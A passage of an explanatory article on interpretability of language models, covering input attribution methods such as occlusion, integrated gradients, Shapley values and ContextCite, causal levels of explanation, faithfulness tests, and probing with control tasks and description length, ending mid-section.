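# Internal representations as explanations of text generation: what probes and activation analysis show about how a language model's output was guided

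## What would count as explaining why a model wrote a given text?

A large language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how likely each possible next piece of text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers by repeating that computation many times. Engineers design a model's training procedure, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Nobody can therefore tell from the design why a model answered a particular prompt as it did, which is what interpretability research tries to find out.

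Some of this research studies the model from the outside. Input attribution, for instance, scores parts of the prompt by their influence on the output. Other work examines activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer and each position in the text as it goes from prompt to output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work that goes inside the model and also intervenes there to establish causes. People mean several different things by "why did it write that?", and whether an internal account explains more than an account of the prompt's influence depends partly on which they mean.

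### One step of generation

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, and the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A standard layer has two parts. Its attention module moves information between positions, so that the vector at a late word can take up something from an earlier one. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, and researchers associate it with transforming information and recalling facts. If h(0) is the starting vector at a position, and a and m are what attention and the MLP add at each layer, then the vector after L layers is

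h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

This leaves out some normalisation steps, which Barez and colleagues treat as approximately a rescaling. Researchers can use the sum to estimate how much each component contributed to the final vector, though what a component adds also depends on what earlier layers added.

The final vector at the last position yields the prediction. From it the model computes a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually means tens of thousands of scores. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For two candidate tokens w and f it has a convenient property:

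p(w) / p(f) = exp(logit(w) − logit(f))

So if w's logit is 2 higher than f's, w is about 7.4 times as likely as f, whatever the other tokens' scores. Software outside the network then draws one token at random according to the probabilities. Depending on the settings, it may flatten or sharpen them first, or just take the most likely token. It appends the token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

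A 300-token answer is therefore the result of 300 linked steps. Each token becomes part of the input for all later ones, so an early draw that could have gone either way may determine the direction of a whole paragraph. Suppose a model gave "However" a probability of 0.40 and "Indeed" 0.35. The computation explains those probabilities, but "However" was selected by chance. Most available methods are better suited to explaining a single step than a long text. According to Barez and colleagues, most current techniques for finding circuits, the parts of a model's computation that together produce a behaviour, address the generation of one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to isolate and summarise.

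### What "guided" can mean

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, continues with "barking". Someone who says that the word "dog" guided this output may mean only that "barking" would have been less likely with "baby" in its place. They may mean that by some middle layer, the vector at "from" already carried the information that there was a dog in the sentence. Or they may mean that a particular computation used that information to produce "barking". For example, one attention head (a unit within an attention module) might have copied information from the position of "dog" to the last position, where a later MLP converted it into a higher logit for "barking". These details are hypothetical, but a full account would have to supply details of this kind. Training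 is a more distant cause of every output, because it set the weights that all these computations use.

Evidence can support one of these claims without supporting the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives a parallel from medicine, where a randomised trial can support the claim that a drug causes recovery without revealing the steps by which it works. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a small neural network that adds three numbers without error. Its output depends on all three, but the correct sums don't show whether it first adds two of them and stores the third separately, or does something else. Information can also be present in an internal state without affecting the next token.

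Some of what shapes an output also lies outside the prompt. In *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse discuss a prompt that redefines pi as 500 and then asks for pi's first digit. In their analysis, two mechanisms compete, one that uses the redefinition and another that recalls the familiar value from memory. If the model answers 3, the word "pi" surely mattered, but the prompt contains no 3.

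### Why this token and not another

Yin and Neubig noticed that common attribution methods, when explaining why a model predicted "barking", often put the most weight on the token just before it, "from". That token is relevant because it rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking". A next token has to satisfy many conditions at once (part of speech, number, tense, meaning), and an ordinary explanation combines the evidence for all of them.

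Their remedy is to ask a contrastive question, namely why the model predicted a target token instead of a named alternative, the foil. For the target "barking", the explanation picks out "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking". One way to compute this is to blank out an input token, record how far the target's score falls, and subtract how far the foil's score falls. If blanking out "from" lowers the scores of "barking" and "crying" equally, its contrastive score is zero. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) applies the same idea directly to logits and scores each input token by its contribution to logit(w) − logit(f), which determines the odds between the target w and the foil f.

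Yin and Neubig tested the approach on pairs of English sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". They wrote rules to mark the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "teenagers". Contrastive scores generally matched these marked words better than ordinary scores did, for both GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo. The ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. In most cases, the advantage of contrastive scores grew with the distance between the marked word and the prediction.

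They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based attribution, and 65.6% with its contrastive version. On the half of the examples where GPT-2 had predicted the wrong word, they were right only about 52% of the time with the contrastive version, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

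These gains are small and were measured on old models, but the case for contrastive questions doesn't depend on them. A model selects each token from tens of thousands of candidates, so "why this token?" has no single answer until someone names the alternative. Different alternatives lead to answers that highlight different parts of the prompt without contradicting one another. The same is true of longer outputs, where the natural alternative may be a refusal or a different conclusion.

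### Causes as things one can change

Saying that "dog" explains "barking" rather than "crying" is a causal claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that saying a component "mediates" or "controls" a behaviour is also a causal claim. They draw on the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward did much to develop. On this account, X explains Y if changing X would change Y. Woodward (1997) described a good explanation as showing both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have differed under different conditions.

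An intervention that tests whether one variable causes another has to be "surgical". Hitchcock and Woodward require that it influence the outcome only through the variable under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses a barometer, whose reading goes along with storms because air pressure affects both. Moving the needle by hand does not change the weather. The entry also describes a drug that does nothing itself, but giving it to patients fails the requirement because they recover faster through the placebo effect.

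Both cases have close counterparts in language models. A pattern in the activations may accompany refusals only because something in an earlier layer produces both. Deleting "dog" from the prompt leaves "Can you stop the from", so any change in the output may come mostly from the broken sentence rather than the missing animal.

The interventionist standard does not by itself favour internal methods because, as the Stanford AI Lab observes, giving a model a different input already counts as an intervention. Internal methods add more places to intervene. Researchers usually look inside the model for representations, which are patterns in the activations that carry information about something. They often also look for directions, which are lines in activation space along which some property seems to vary. A feature is a unit of analysis in activations, often a direction that responds to one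 recognisable concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set.

Once researchers have such a unit, they can alter it. Ablation removes a component, feature or direction from the computation to see what changes. Steering adds a vector to an activation to push the output in a chosen way. Activation patching replaces an activation with the matching one from another run. Jin and Harrasse describe both steering and ablation with one direction, which they obtain from the difference between average activations on reasoning questions and on memory questions. They add the direction to adjust the model's reasoning and remove it to weaken that reasoning.

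### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim at a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with the example of refusal.

At the level of observation, a researcher collects prompts, notes which ones the model refuses, and checks whether the activations at some layer predict the refusals. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. If the probe beats suitable baselines, refusal is decodable at that layer. This does not show that the layer computes refusal, or that anything later in the model depends on the pattern the probe detects.

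Researchers intervene by overwriting the activations and comparing refusal rates with and without the edit. A difference shows that an edit at this point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that this is the only refusal mechanism, because other pathways may have the same effect. The result also may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

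A counterfactual question concerns one case. The model complied with this particular jailbreak; would a certain change to its activations have made it refuse?

Jin and Harrasse summarize part of the warning as "Decodable ≠ used ≠ real". Information counts as used here if altering it inside the model changes the output in the way its content predicts. Much of the dispute over probes is about whether decodable information is also used.

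Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the narrowest cases, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation altered and measure the new logits, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The edit itself is harder to interpret. The altered vector may represent the same state minus one piece of information, or a state the model would never reach on any real text, and a rerun cannot show which. The researcher must also decide what to hold fixed, including the random draws when the answer is long. If the two runs use different random numbers, the texts may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit.

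Published claims often leave the level unclear. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That figure depends on how they assigned verbs such as "encodes" to the levels. They attribute the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

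An explanation of a model's output is faithful if it matches what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or plausible without being faithful. A chatbot will readily give a reason for a sentence it has just written, but that reason is also generated text and is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the sentence.

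Plausible explanations can mislead researchers too. Barez and colleagues complain that the field often validates its methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. Even a quantitative test may reward plausibility. Yin and Neubig's grammar test gives a method credit for highlighting "teenagers", the word a linguist would point to. If GPT-2 arrived at "themselves" by some statistical shortcut, a faithful explanation would score badly. Their study with students is a better test because it measures whether an explanation helps people predict what the model did, including its mistakes.

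In one sense, a faithful explanation is easy to give. The Stanford AI Lab notes that a neural network is a closed, deterministic system whose builders know every causal relation between its parts. One could explain any set of logits by walking through the arithmetic. That explanation would be entirely faithful, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know whether the model treats groups fairly or is safe to deploy. They need an explanation in higher-level terms, which has to leave out most of the arithmetic. A higher-level explanation can still be tested, because it implies what should happen when part of the model's internal state is changed. If information about a dog at some layer made "barking" more likely relative to "crying", then replacing it at that layer with information about a baby should shift the odds toward "crying".

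## What does input attribution show, and what does it leave out?

Input attribution methods give each word in the prompt a score, which is a simple kind of higher-level explanation. The scores divide responsibility for a single number F that depends on the prompt, such as the logit of "barking", its probability, or the difference between its logit and that of "crying". Methods divide this responsibility differently, so two methods can give the same word different scores even if neither contains a mistake.

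### Four ways to score a word

Occlusion removes one word and records how far F falls:

occlusion(i) = F(prompt) − F(prompt without word i)

This answers a clear question about one change and costs one extra run of the model per word. "Without" still needs a decision, because software can delete the word, put a placeholder in its place or set its vector to zero, and each choice damages the prompt differently. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid leaving a hole. They compare the response's probability under the full prompt with its probability when the token could have been anything, weighting each alternative by how likely the model finds it in that place:

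A(i) = log [ p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with token i unspecified) ]

On this measure the alternatives to "dog" are mostly words that fit the sentence.

Gradient times input uses calculus instead of removal. The gradient measures how fast F would change if one nudged a number in a word's vector. For each such number x(i) the score is

gradient × input(i) = x(i) × ∂F/∂x(i)

and a word's score is the sum over its vector. In a linear model this is exactly each input's contribution, its coefficient times its value. Neural networks aren't linear, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how the method can fail. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although the output would have been 0 without it.

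Their own method, integrated gradients, chooses a baseline x′ to stand for the absence of the input and averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to the actual input x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x(i) dα

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the input's distance from the baseline, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. A baseline is harder to choose for text than for images, where a black picture is a natural candidate. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a vector of zeros for text. Ordinarily no word has that vector, and the points between it and a real word's vector don't correspond to words either, so the method averages gradients over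 inputs that the model never receives in normal use.

Shapley values come from the economic literature on sharing the cost of a joint project. One adds the words to an empty prompt one at a time, notes how much F rises when word i arrives, and averages over all n! orders of the n words:

Shapley(i) = (1/n!) × Σ over orders [ F(S and i) − F(S) ]

Here S is the set of words already present when i is added. The scores are complete, like those of integrated gradients, but the two methods can disagree. Suppose F returns the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change in F to the smaller input, while Shapley values split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients for other reasons, concede that preferring one answer in this case seems "somewhat subjective".

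They also point out that an exact Shapley calculation is impractical for long inputs. Even one ordering of n inputs takes n runs of the model, whereas integrated gradients needs between 20 and 300 gradient calls in total. The Shapley calculation also runs the model on mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like the training data, which in text would be sentences with arbitrary words missing.

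### Two words, two rules, one answer

Suppose a quantity F depends on whether two words appear in a prompt, and is 0 when both are absent. Under one rule, F is 4 only if both words are present, while under another, it is 4 if at least one is present. The actual prompt contains both words, so F is 4 under both rules.

If both words are necessary, whichever arrives first adds 0 and whichever arrives second adds 4. Each word comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 2. If either suffices, the first to arrive adds 4 and the second adds nothing, and the average is again 2 for each. Occlusion gives quite different results:

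| Rule | Occlusion | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| F is 4 only with both words | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| F is 4 with either word | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 |

The gradient methods need F to be defined for inputs between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). A simple choice is 4ab for the both-words rule and 4(a + b − ab) for the either-word rule. With these formulas, gradient times input matches occlusion, and integrated gradients matches Shapley values.

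Occlusion distinguishes the rules, but its zeros can mislead, because both words can score zero even when the output depends entirely on the pair. Prompts often contain repetition, and if a name occurs twice, deleting either occurrence may change nothing. Shapley values reflect that the pair matters, but they cannot show whether deleting one word would lower F by 4 or leave it unchanged. A complete description of the behaviour requires F for all four combinations of words, which takes four runs. For the sentences in a 98-sentence document, it would take about 3 × 10²⁹ runs.

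### From one token to a passage

Contrastive attribution changes only F. Yin and Neubig subtract the foil's score from the target's, which works for all four methods because each is linear in F.

Longer outputs need more adaptation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, ask which sentences of a supplied document led a model to write a selected passage. Their software removes random subsets of sentences, each sentence having an even chance of staying, and has the model compute the probability p of the original passage each time. The model does not write a new answer. It scores the old passage, given the shortened document, the question and the response so far. The software then converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower bound, and fits a linear approximation:

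log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w(1)v(1) + … + w(d)v(d)

Each v is 1 if the sentence was kept and 0 if it was removed, and each weight w is that sentence's score. A few sentences usually account for a passage, so the weights are fitted with LASSO, which pushes small weights to zero and keeps the number of runs low. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and 32 runs, each with a random set of sentences removed, were enough for a good fit. Two sentences appeared to be mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

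Not every example is additive in that way. In the two-word case, fitting an ordinary linear approximation to the four values of F gives weights of 2 and 2 under both rules, and every prediction is wrong by 1. A poor fit at least gives some warning that the words interact, which a list of scores alone does not.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also distinguish sentences that cause a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement, but a search for supporting evidence would probably miss it.

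Their method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) therefore train a separate network on a model's prompts and responses to judge which prompt sentences and response sentences belong together. They call the scores observational rather than causal, which seems right, because a prompt sentence may fit a response sentence without having influenced it.

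### Influence through text already written

Scoring an input passage "given the response so far" can miss influence that passed through the response itself. Suppose a model solves an arithmetic problem by first writing that 6 and 4 make 10, and then that twice 10 is 20. Removing the input sentence with the 6 may hardly change the probability of "20", even though the 6 mattered, because the method holds the model's earlier text fixed and the 10 is still there.

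Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover this indirect influence. For every generated sentence they score all earlier sentences, both those of the prompt and those the model wrote. They set negative scores to zero, rescale the rest to sum to 1 and enter them in a matrix A with a row for each sentence. Multiplying along the links and adding up all routes gives the total influence:

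Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a working step takes 0.8 of its influence from prompt sentence 1 and 0.2 from sentence 2, and the final answer takes 0.9 from the working step and 0.1 from sentence 2. Counting direct links only, sentence 1 gets nothing and sentence 2 gets 0.1. Counting routes through the working step as well, sentence 1 gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and sentence 2 gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. (The nodes of this graph are pieces of text, unlike those of the feature attribution graphs that other researchers draw from activations.)

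Walker and Ewetz tested the method on school mathematics problems with distractor sentences added, using two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models. They measured what share of the problem's real sentences received roughly equal credit. The share rose from 0.262 to 0.437 with occlusion-style scores on Llama 3 8B. Across five attribution methods and four models, the graph did better in 17 of 20 comparisons. This partly tests plausibility, since a model may not rely equally on every sentence a person would consider necessary. Their deletion tests don't have that weakness, and the graph did better in all 40 of those comparisons on the mathematics problems, with an average improvement of 16%.

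The graph rests on strong assumptions. It leaves out evidence that counted against an output, and it treats influence as flowing along links in fixed proportions. If a working step depends on sentence 1 only for its format, and the answer takes only a number from that step, multiplying the proportions still gives sentence 1 credit for the answer. Walker and Ewetz call the framework a structured abstraction and do not present it as an interpretation of the model's internal computation.

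### Testing scores by deletion

The usual test of an attribution method is to delete the words it ranks highest. If those words mattered, the output's probability should fall sharply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two versions of this test. In one, they remove the k highest-scoring sentences and measure how much the log-probability of the response falls. In the other, they remove random subsets of the sentences, predict the effect of each removal from the summed scores, and check whether the predictions rank the actual effects correctly.

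No method can beat occlusion on the first test when k is 1, because occlusion by definition ranks first the sentence whose removal does the most damage. Deletion tests thus measure how well scores predict the effects of deletions. That may be exactly what a user wants to know, but it doesn't establish that the scores are faithful in general.

A complementary test keeps only the highest-ranked words and checks whether the model still produces the same output. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, replacing the vectors of excluded tokens with zeros. The totals below are the score for keeping the top tokens minus the score for removing them, so higher is better. Known 1000 tests factual recall, SQuAD v2.0 contains questions about passages, and IMDb contains film reviews.

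| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |

Plain gradients did worse than random scores on two of the three datasets, which fits the argument about flat regions. Integrated gradients did much better, but averaged attention weights beat it on all three. Jantsch and colleagues' method, which traces a target token backward through the network's layers, had the highest total on each dataset.

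These comparisons have a known problem. Sundararajan and colleagues observed that an altered image can be unlike any training image, and a score may drop merely for that reason. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the effects of the altered data, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. The same problem can arise when many words in a prompt are zeroed.

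Some researchers therefore use a softer test, which treats each word's score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in the prompt nine times out of ten, and one with 0.1 stays once in ten. The sufficiency version compares the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

Soft-NS = max(0, D(0) − D(kept)) / D(0)

D(kept) is the distance between the original probabilities and those for the thinned prompt, and D(0) is the corresponding distance when every word vector is set to zero. A value near 1 means the kept words nearly reproduced the original prediction.

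Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can look more faithful under this design just because it gives high scores to everything and so keeps more of the prompt. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept about 80 words on average and reached 0.132 on the faithfulness measure Soft-NS, while integrated gradients kept about 18 words and reached 0.089.

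They correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen separately for each method so that the average score equals a common target. Each method then keeps the same expected share of words, and they repeat the comparison for targets from 5% to 95%. Averaged over five datasets, Llama's corrected sufficiency scores were 0.427 for random numbers, 0.504 for integrated gradients and 0.500 for plain gradients. This ordering is more sensible, but the advantage over random scores appeared only when more than half the words were kept. In the companion test, which removes high-scoring words, random numbers still scored better than attention on average (0.779 against 0.768). Plain gradients also nearly tied with integrated gradients here, although they did far worse in Jantsch and colleagues' tests of the same model. The two results are compatible because the datasets and details of the tests differ,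 but a claim that one method is "more faithful" is hard to interpret unless it names the test.

### What scores cannot settle

A user may be unable to answer their question even with a perfectly computed score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this for a broad class of methods and questions. They consider someone who uses an input's score to infer how the model would respond to changes in that input. For example, a loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

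The theorem covers any method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. There are two further conditions:

- The input can take a range of values around its actual value, and the baseline gives some weight to values beyond the neighbourhood in question. The proof assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.
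- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any specified way near the actual input and follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose a user wants to tell from the scores alone which of two local behaviours a model has, such as whether its output rises or falls with a given input. Any decision rule the user picks has a worst-case rate of correct answers for each kind of model. By the theorem, these two rates cannot add up to more than 1. A coin toss already achieves that, because it is right half the time in both cases.

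A positive score does not imply that increasing the input would increase the output, and a zero score does not imply that the model ignores the input. For a model with one input, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 1, completeness fixes the score at F(1) − F(0), whatever happens in between. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 and keeps rising. Another's climbs from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point, then falls, passing through 1 at the actual value. Both inputs get a score of 1, although a small increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second. The general proof likewise changes the function outside the neighbourhood of the actual input to produce any desired score.

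This is a worst-case result, and attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but not with language models. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases, both at predicting the direction of an effect and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to an input. Simpler local methods, such as the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, which makes sense because both tasks concerned small changes to the input. No method clearly beat guessing on the image data.

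The theorem covers questions about small changes to a word's vector, because the vector consists of continuous numbers. It does not obviously cover questions about whether a word is present or absent, because there are only two values and one of them is the baseline. But the two-word example shows a similar failure for these questions, since scores of 2 and 2 are compatible both with a large effect from deleting one word and with no effect at all.

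The remedy of Bilodeau and colleagues is to define the task first and then answer it by running the model repeatedly. Suppose one wants to know whether an input can move the output by at least ε within a distance δ, and the output never changes faster than L times the input. A test that tries n random values then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

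With L = 1, an effect of 1% and a range of 5%, five runs give a detection rate of about 92% for one input. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs require roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%. Some questions about language models need far fewer runs. To find out whether a particular document changed the probability of a fixed answer, one can remove the document and score the answer again. The result holds for that document and that way of removing it.

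### Two networks with the same scores

A method that uses only the relation between inputs and outputs must give the same scores to two networks that compute the same function in different ways, and more runs do not remove this limit. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and count it as a virtue. They define attribution as assigning credit for the output to the inputs, which makes no reference to how the network works. A network often has more parameters than its function requires, so training from different starting points may produce networks that have different weights but compute the same function. If their attributions differed, the differences would reflect accidents of training.

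Two older methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, break the invariance requirement. Both pass credit backward through the layers using finite differences instead of gradients. Gradients obey the chain rule, so intermediate steps cancel out of the result. Finite differences generally do not, so the scores depend on how the network splits its computation into steps. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP, a popular way of computing Shapley values, among the methods that satisfy invariance, and says the requirement is meant to keep information about architecture out of the scores.

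Someone asking what happened between prompt and output needs to know the intermediate steps, which input attribution leaves out. Two networks that add three numbers, like the one the Stanford AI Lab described, might do so in different orders, with one computing (a + b) + c and the other a + (b + c). For inputs 2, 3 and 5 and a baseline of zero, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give scores of 2, 3 and 5 for both networks. These scores are correct, but they don't show the intermediate sum, which is 5 in the first network and 8 in the second. Shilpika and colleagues acknowledge this limit, stating that their measure is independent of the model's computational structure and that they make no claims about its decision process.

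Methods that read attention weights or trace credit through layers can assign different scores to networks that always give the same outputs, but they still produce only one number per word. A difference between two lists of scores would indicate that the networks differ somewhere, but not which intermediate quantity they compute. How often real language models differ in ways that matter but do not affect their outputs is a separate, empirical question.

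### Knowledge without a token

Input attribution scores only the tokens in the prompt, so it can't credit knowledge stored in the model's weights, such as the value of pi. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", occlusion will probably give "France" a high score, because a different country would have called for a different city. If the prompt also included a sentence stating that Paris is the capital, "France" might still score highly. The score shows that the word affected the answer, but not whether the model copied the fact from the prompt or recalled it from its weights.

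Cohen-Wang and colleagues handle one version of this problem well. If a model draws a statement from its training rather than from the supplied document, their method should credit no sentence in the document. A lack of credit is then informative, unless redundancy caused it. Plain occlusion removes one sentence at a time, so when a document states a fact twice, both sentences may score zero. Random removal sometimes takes out both at once, which reveals their joint effect.

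Methods that force the scores to a fixed total obscure the weights' contribution. In the graph of Walker and Ewetz, the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1 by construction, even if most of the content came from training. Completeness excludes the baseline score F(x′), which reflects what the weights favour without the prompt, but it still distributes all of F(x) − F(x′) among the words, including the part that arose because "France" triggered a stored association. Separating that part from copying requires evidence of what the model did with the word after reading it.

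## What does a probe measure?

Researchers who want to find out what a model did with the words in a prompt often start by training a probe on the model's activations, keeping the model itself fixed. Probes take little compute to train and are often very accurate. Most disagreement about them is over what that accuracy is evidence of.

### Building a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. They chose a property, whether a statement is true, and took 1,594 labelled sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each sentence and stored the residual stream at the final token, because attention gives that position access to everything before it. At every layer, they fitted a separate probe to 1,116 of the sentences and tested it on the other 478. The probe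 is linear:

p(true | h) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, μ is the average activation over the training sentences, and w holds one learned weight per number. If the activation had only two numbers, weights of (2, −1) and a centred activation of (1, 0.5) would give 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, which σ turns into a probability of 0.82. The vector w is the "truth direction" at that layer. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, a linear probe has a row of weights for each value and applies softmax to the resulting scores. Larger probes add one or two hidden layers between the activation and the output.

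Poulis and colleagues report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly but in reverse order.

Researchers also have to decide which layer to report. Picking the layer with the best test score would inflate the result, so *Why2Speak* (2026) selects the layer using only the training data.

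### Probes that learn random labels

A probe's high accuracy may come from what the probe learned rather than from what the model represents. If activations preserve everything in the text, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much the probe itself contributes to accuracy.

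In "love is blind", the word "blind" is an adjective, while in "greed can blind love" it is a verb. For their control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and kept it in every sentence, so "blind" might count as a preposition in both. A probe can get these tags right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They then subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

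In a test on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe got 972 of every 1,000 words right with the real tags and 712 with the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 percentage points. A probe with one hidden layer got 973 and 928 right, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's tiny advantage in accuracy may therefore reflect its greater capacity to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

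Two layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

Some researchers dispute selectivity as a measure. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, see no reason to penalise memorisation, because it is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. For example, an activation that identifies the word "blind" contains the information needed to look up that word's random tag. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it appear to be the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

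Control labels should also test for the shortcut a researcher is worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

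### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when p is close to 1. But Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to provide one.

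In their "online" version, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, use them to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and t(i) labels sent by the end of block i, the total is

L = t(1) × log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(i)(labels in block i + 1 | activations)

where p(i) is the probe trained on the first t(i) examples. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and Alice sends 10 of them first, at a cost of 10 bits. If a probe trained on those 10 gives every remaining correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 90 cost about 13.7 bits, for a total of about 24. If the labels are random and the probe can only guess, the total is 100.

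A second, "variational" version charges for the probe's weights directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(label | activation)]

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the cost of the probe and the second is the cost of the labels. Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers:

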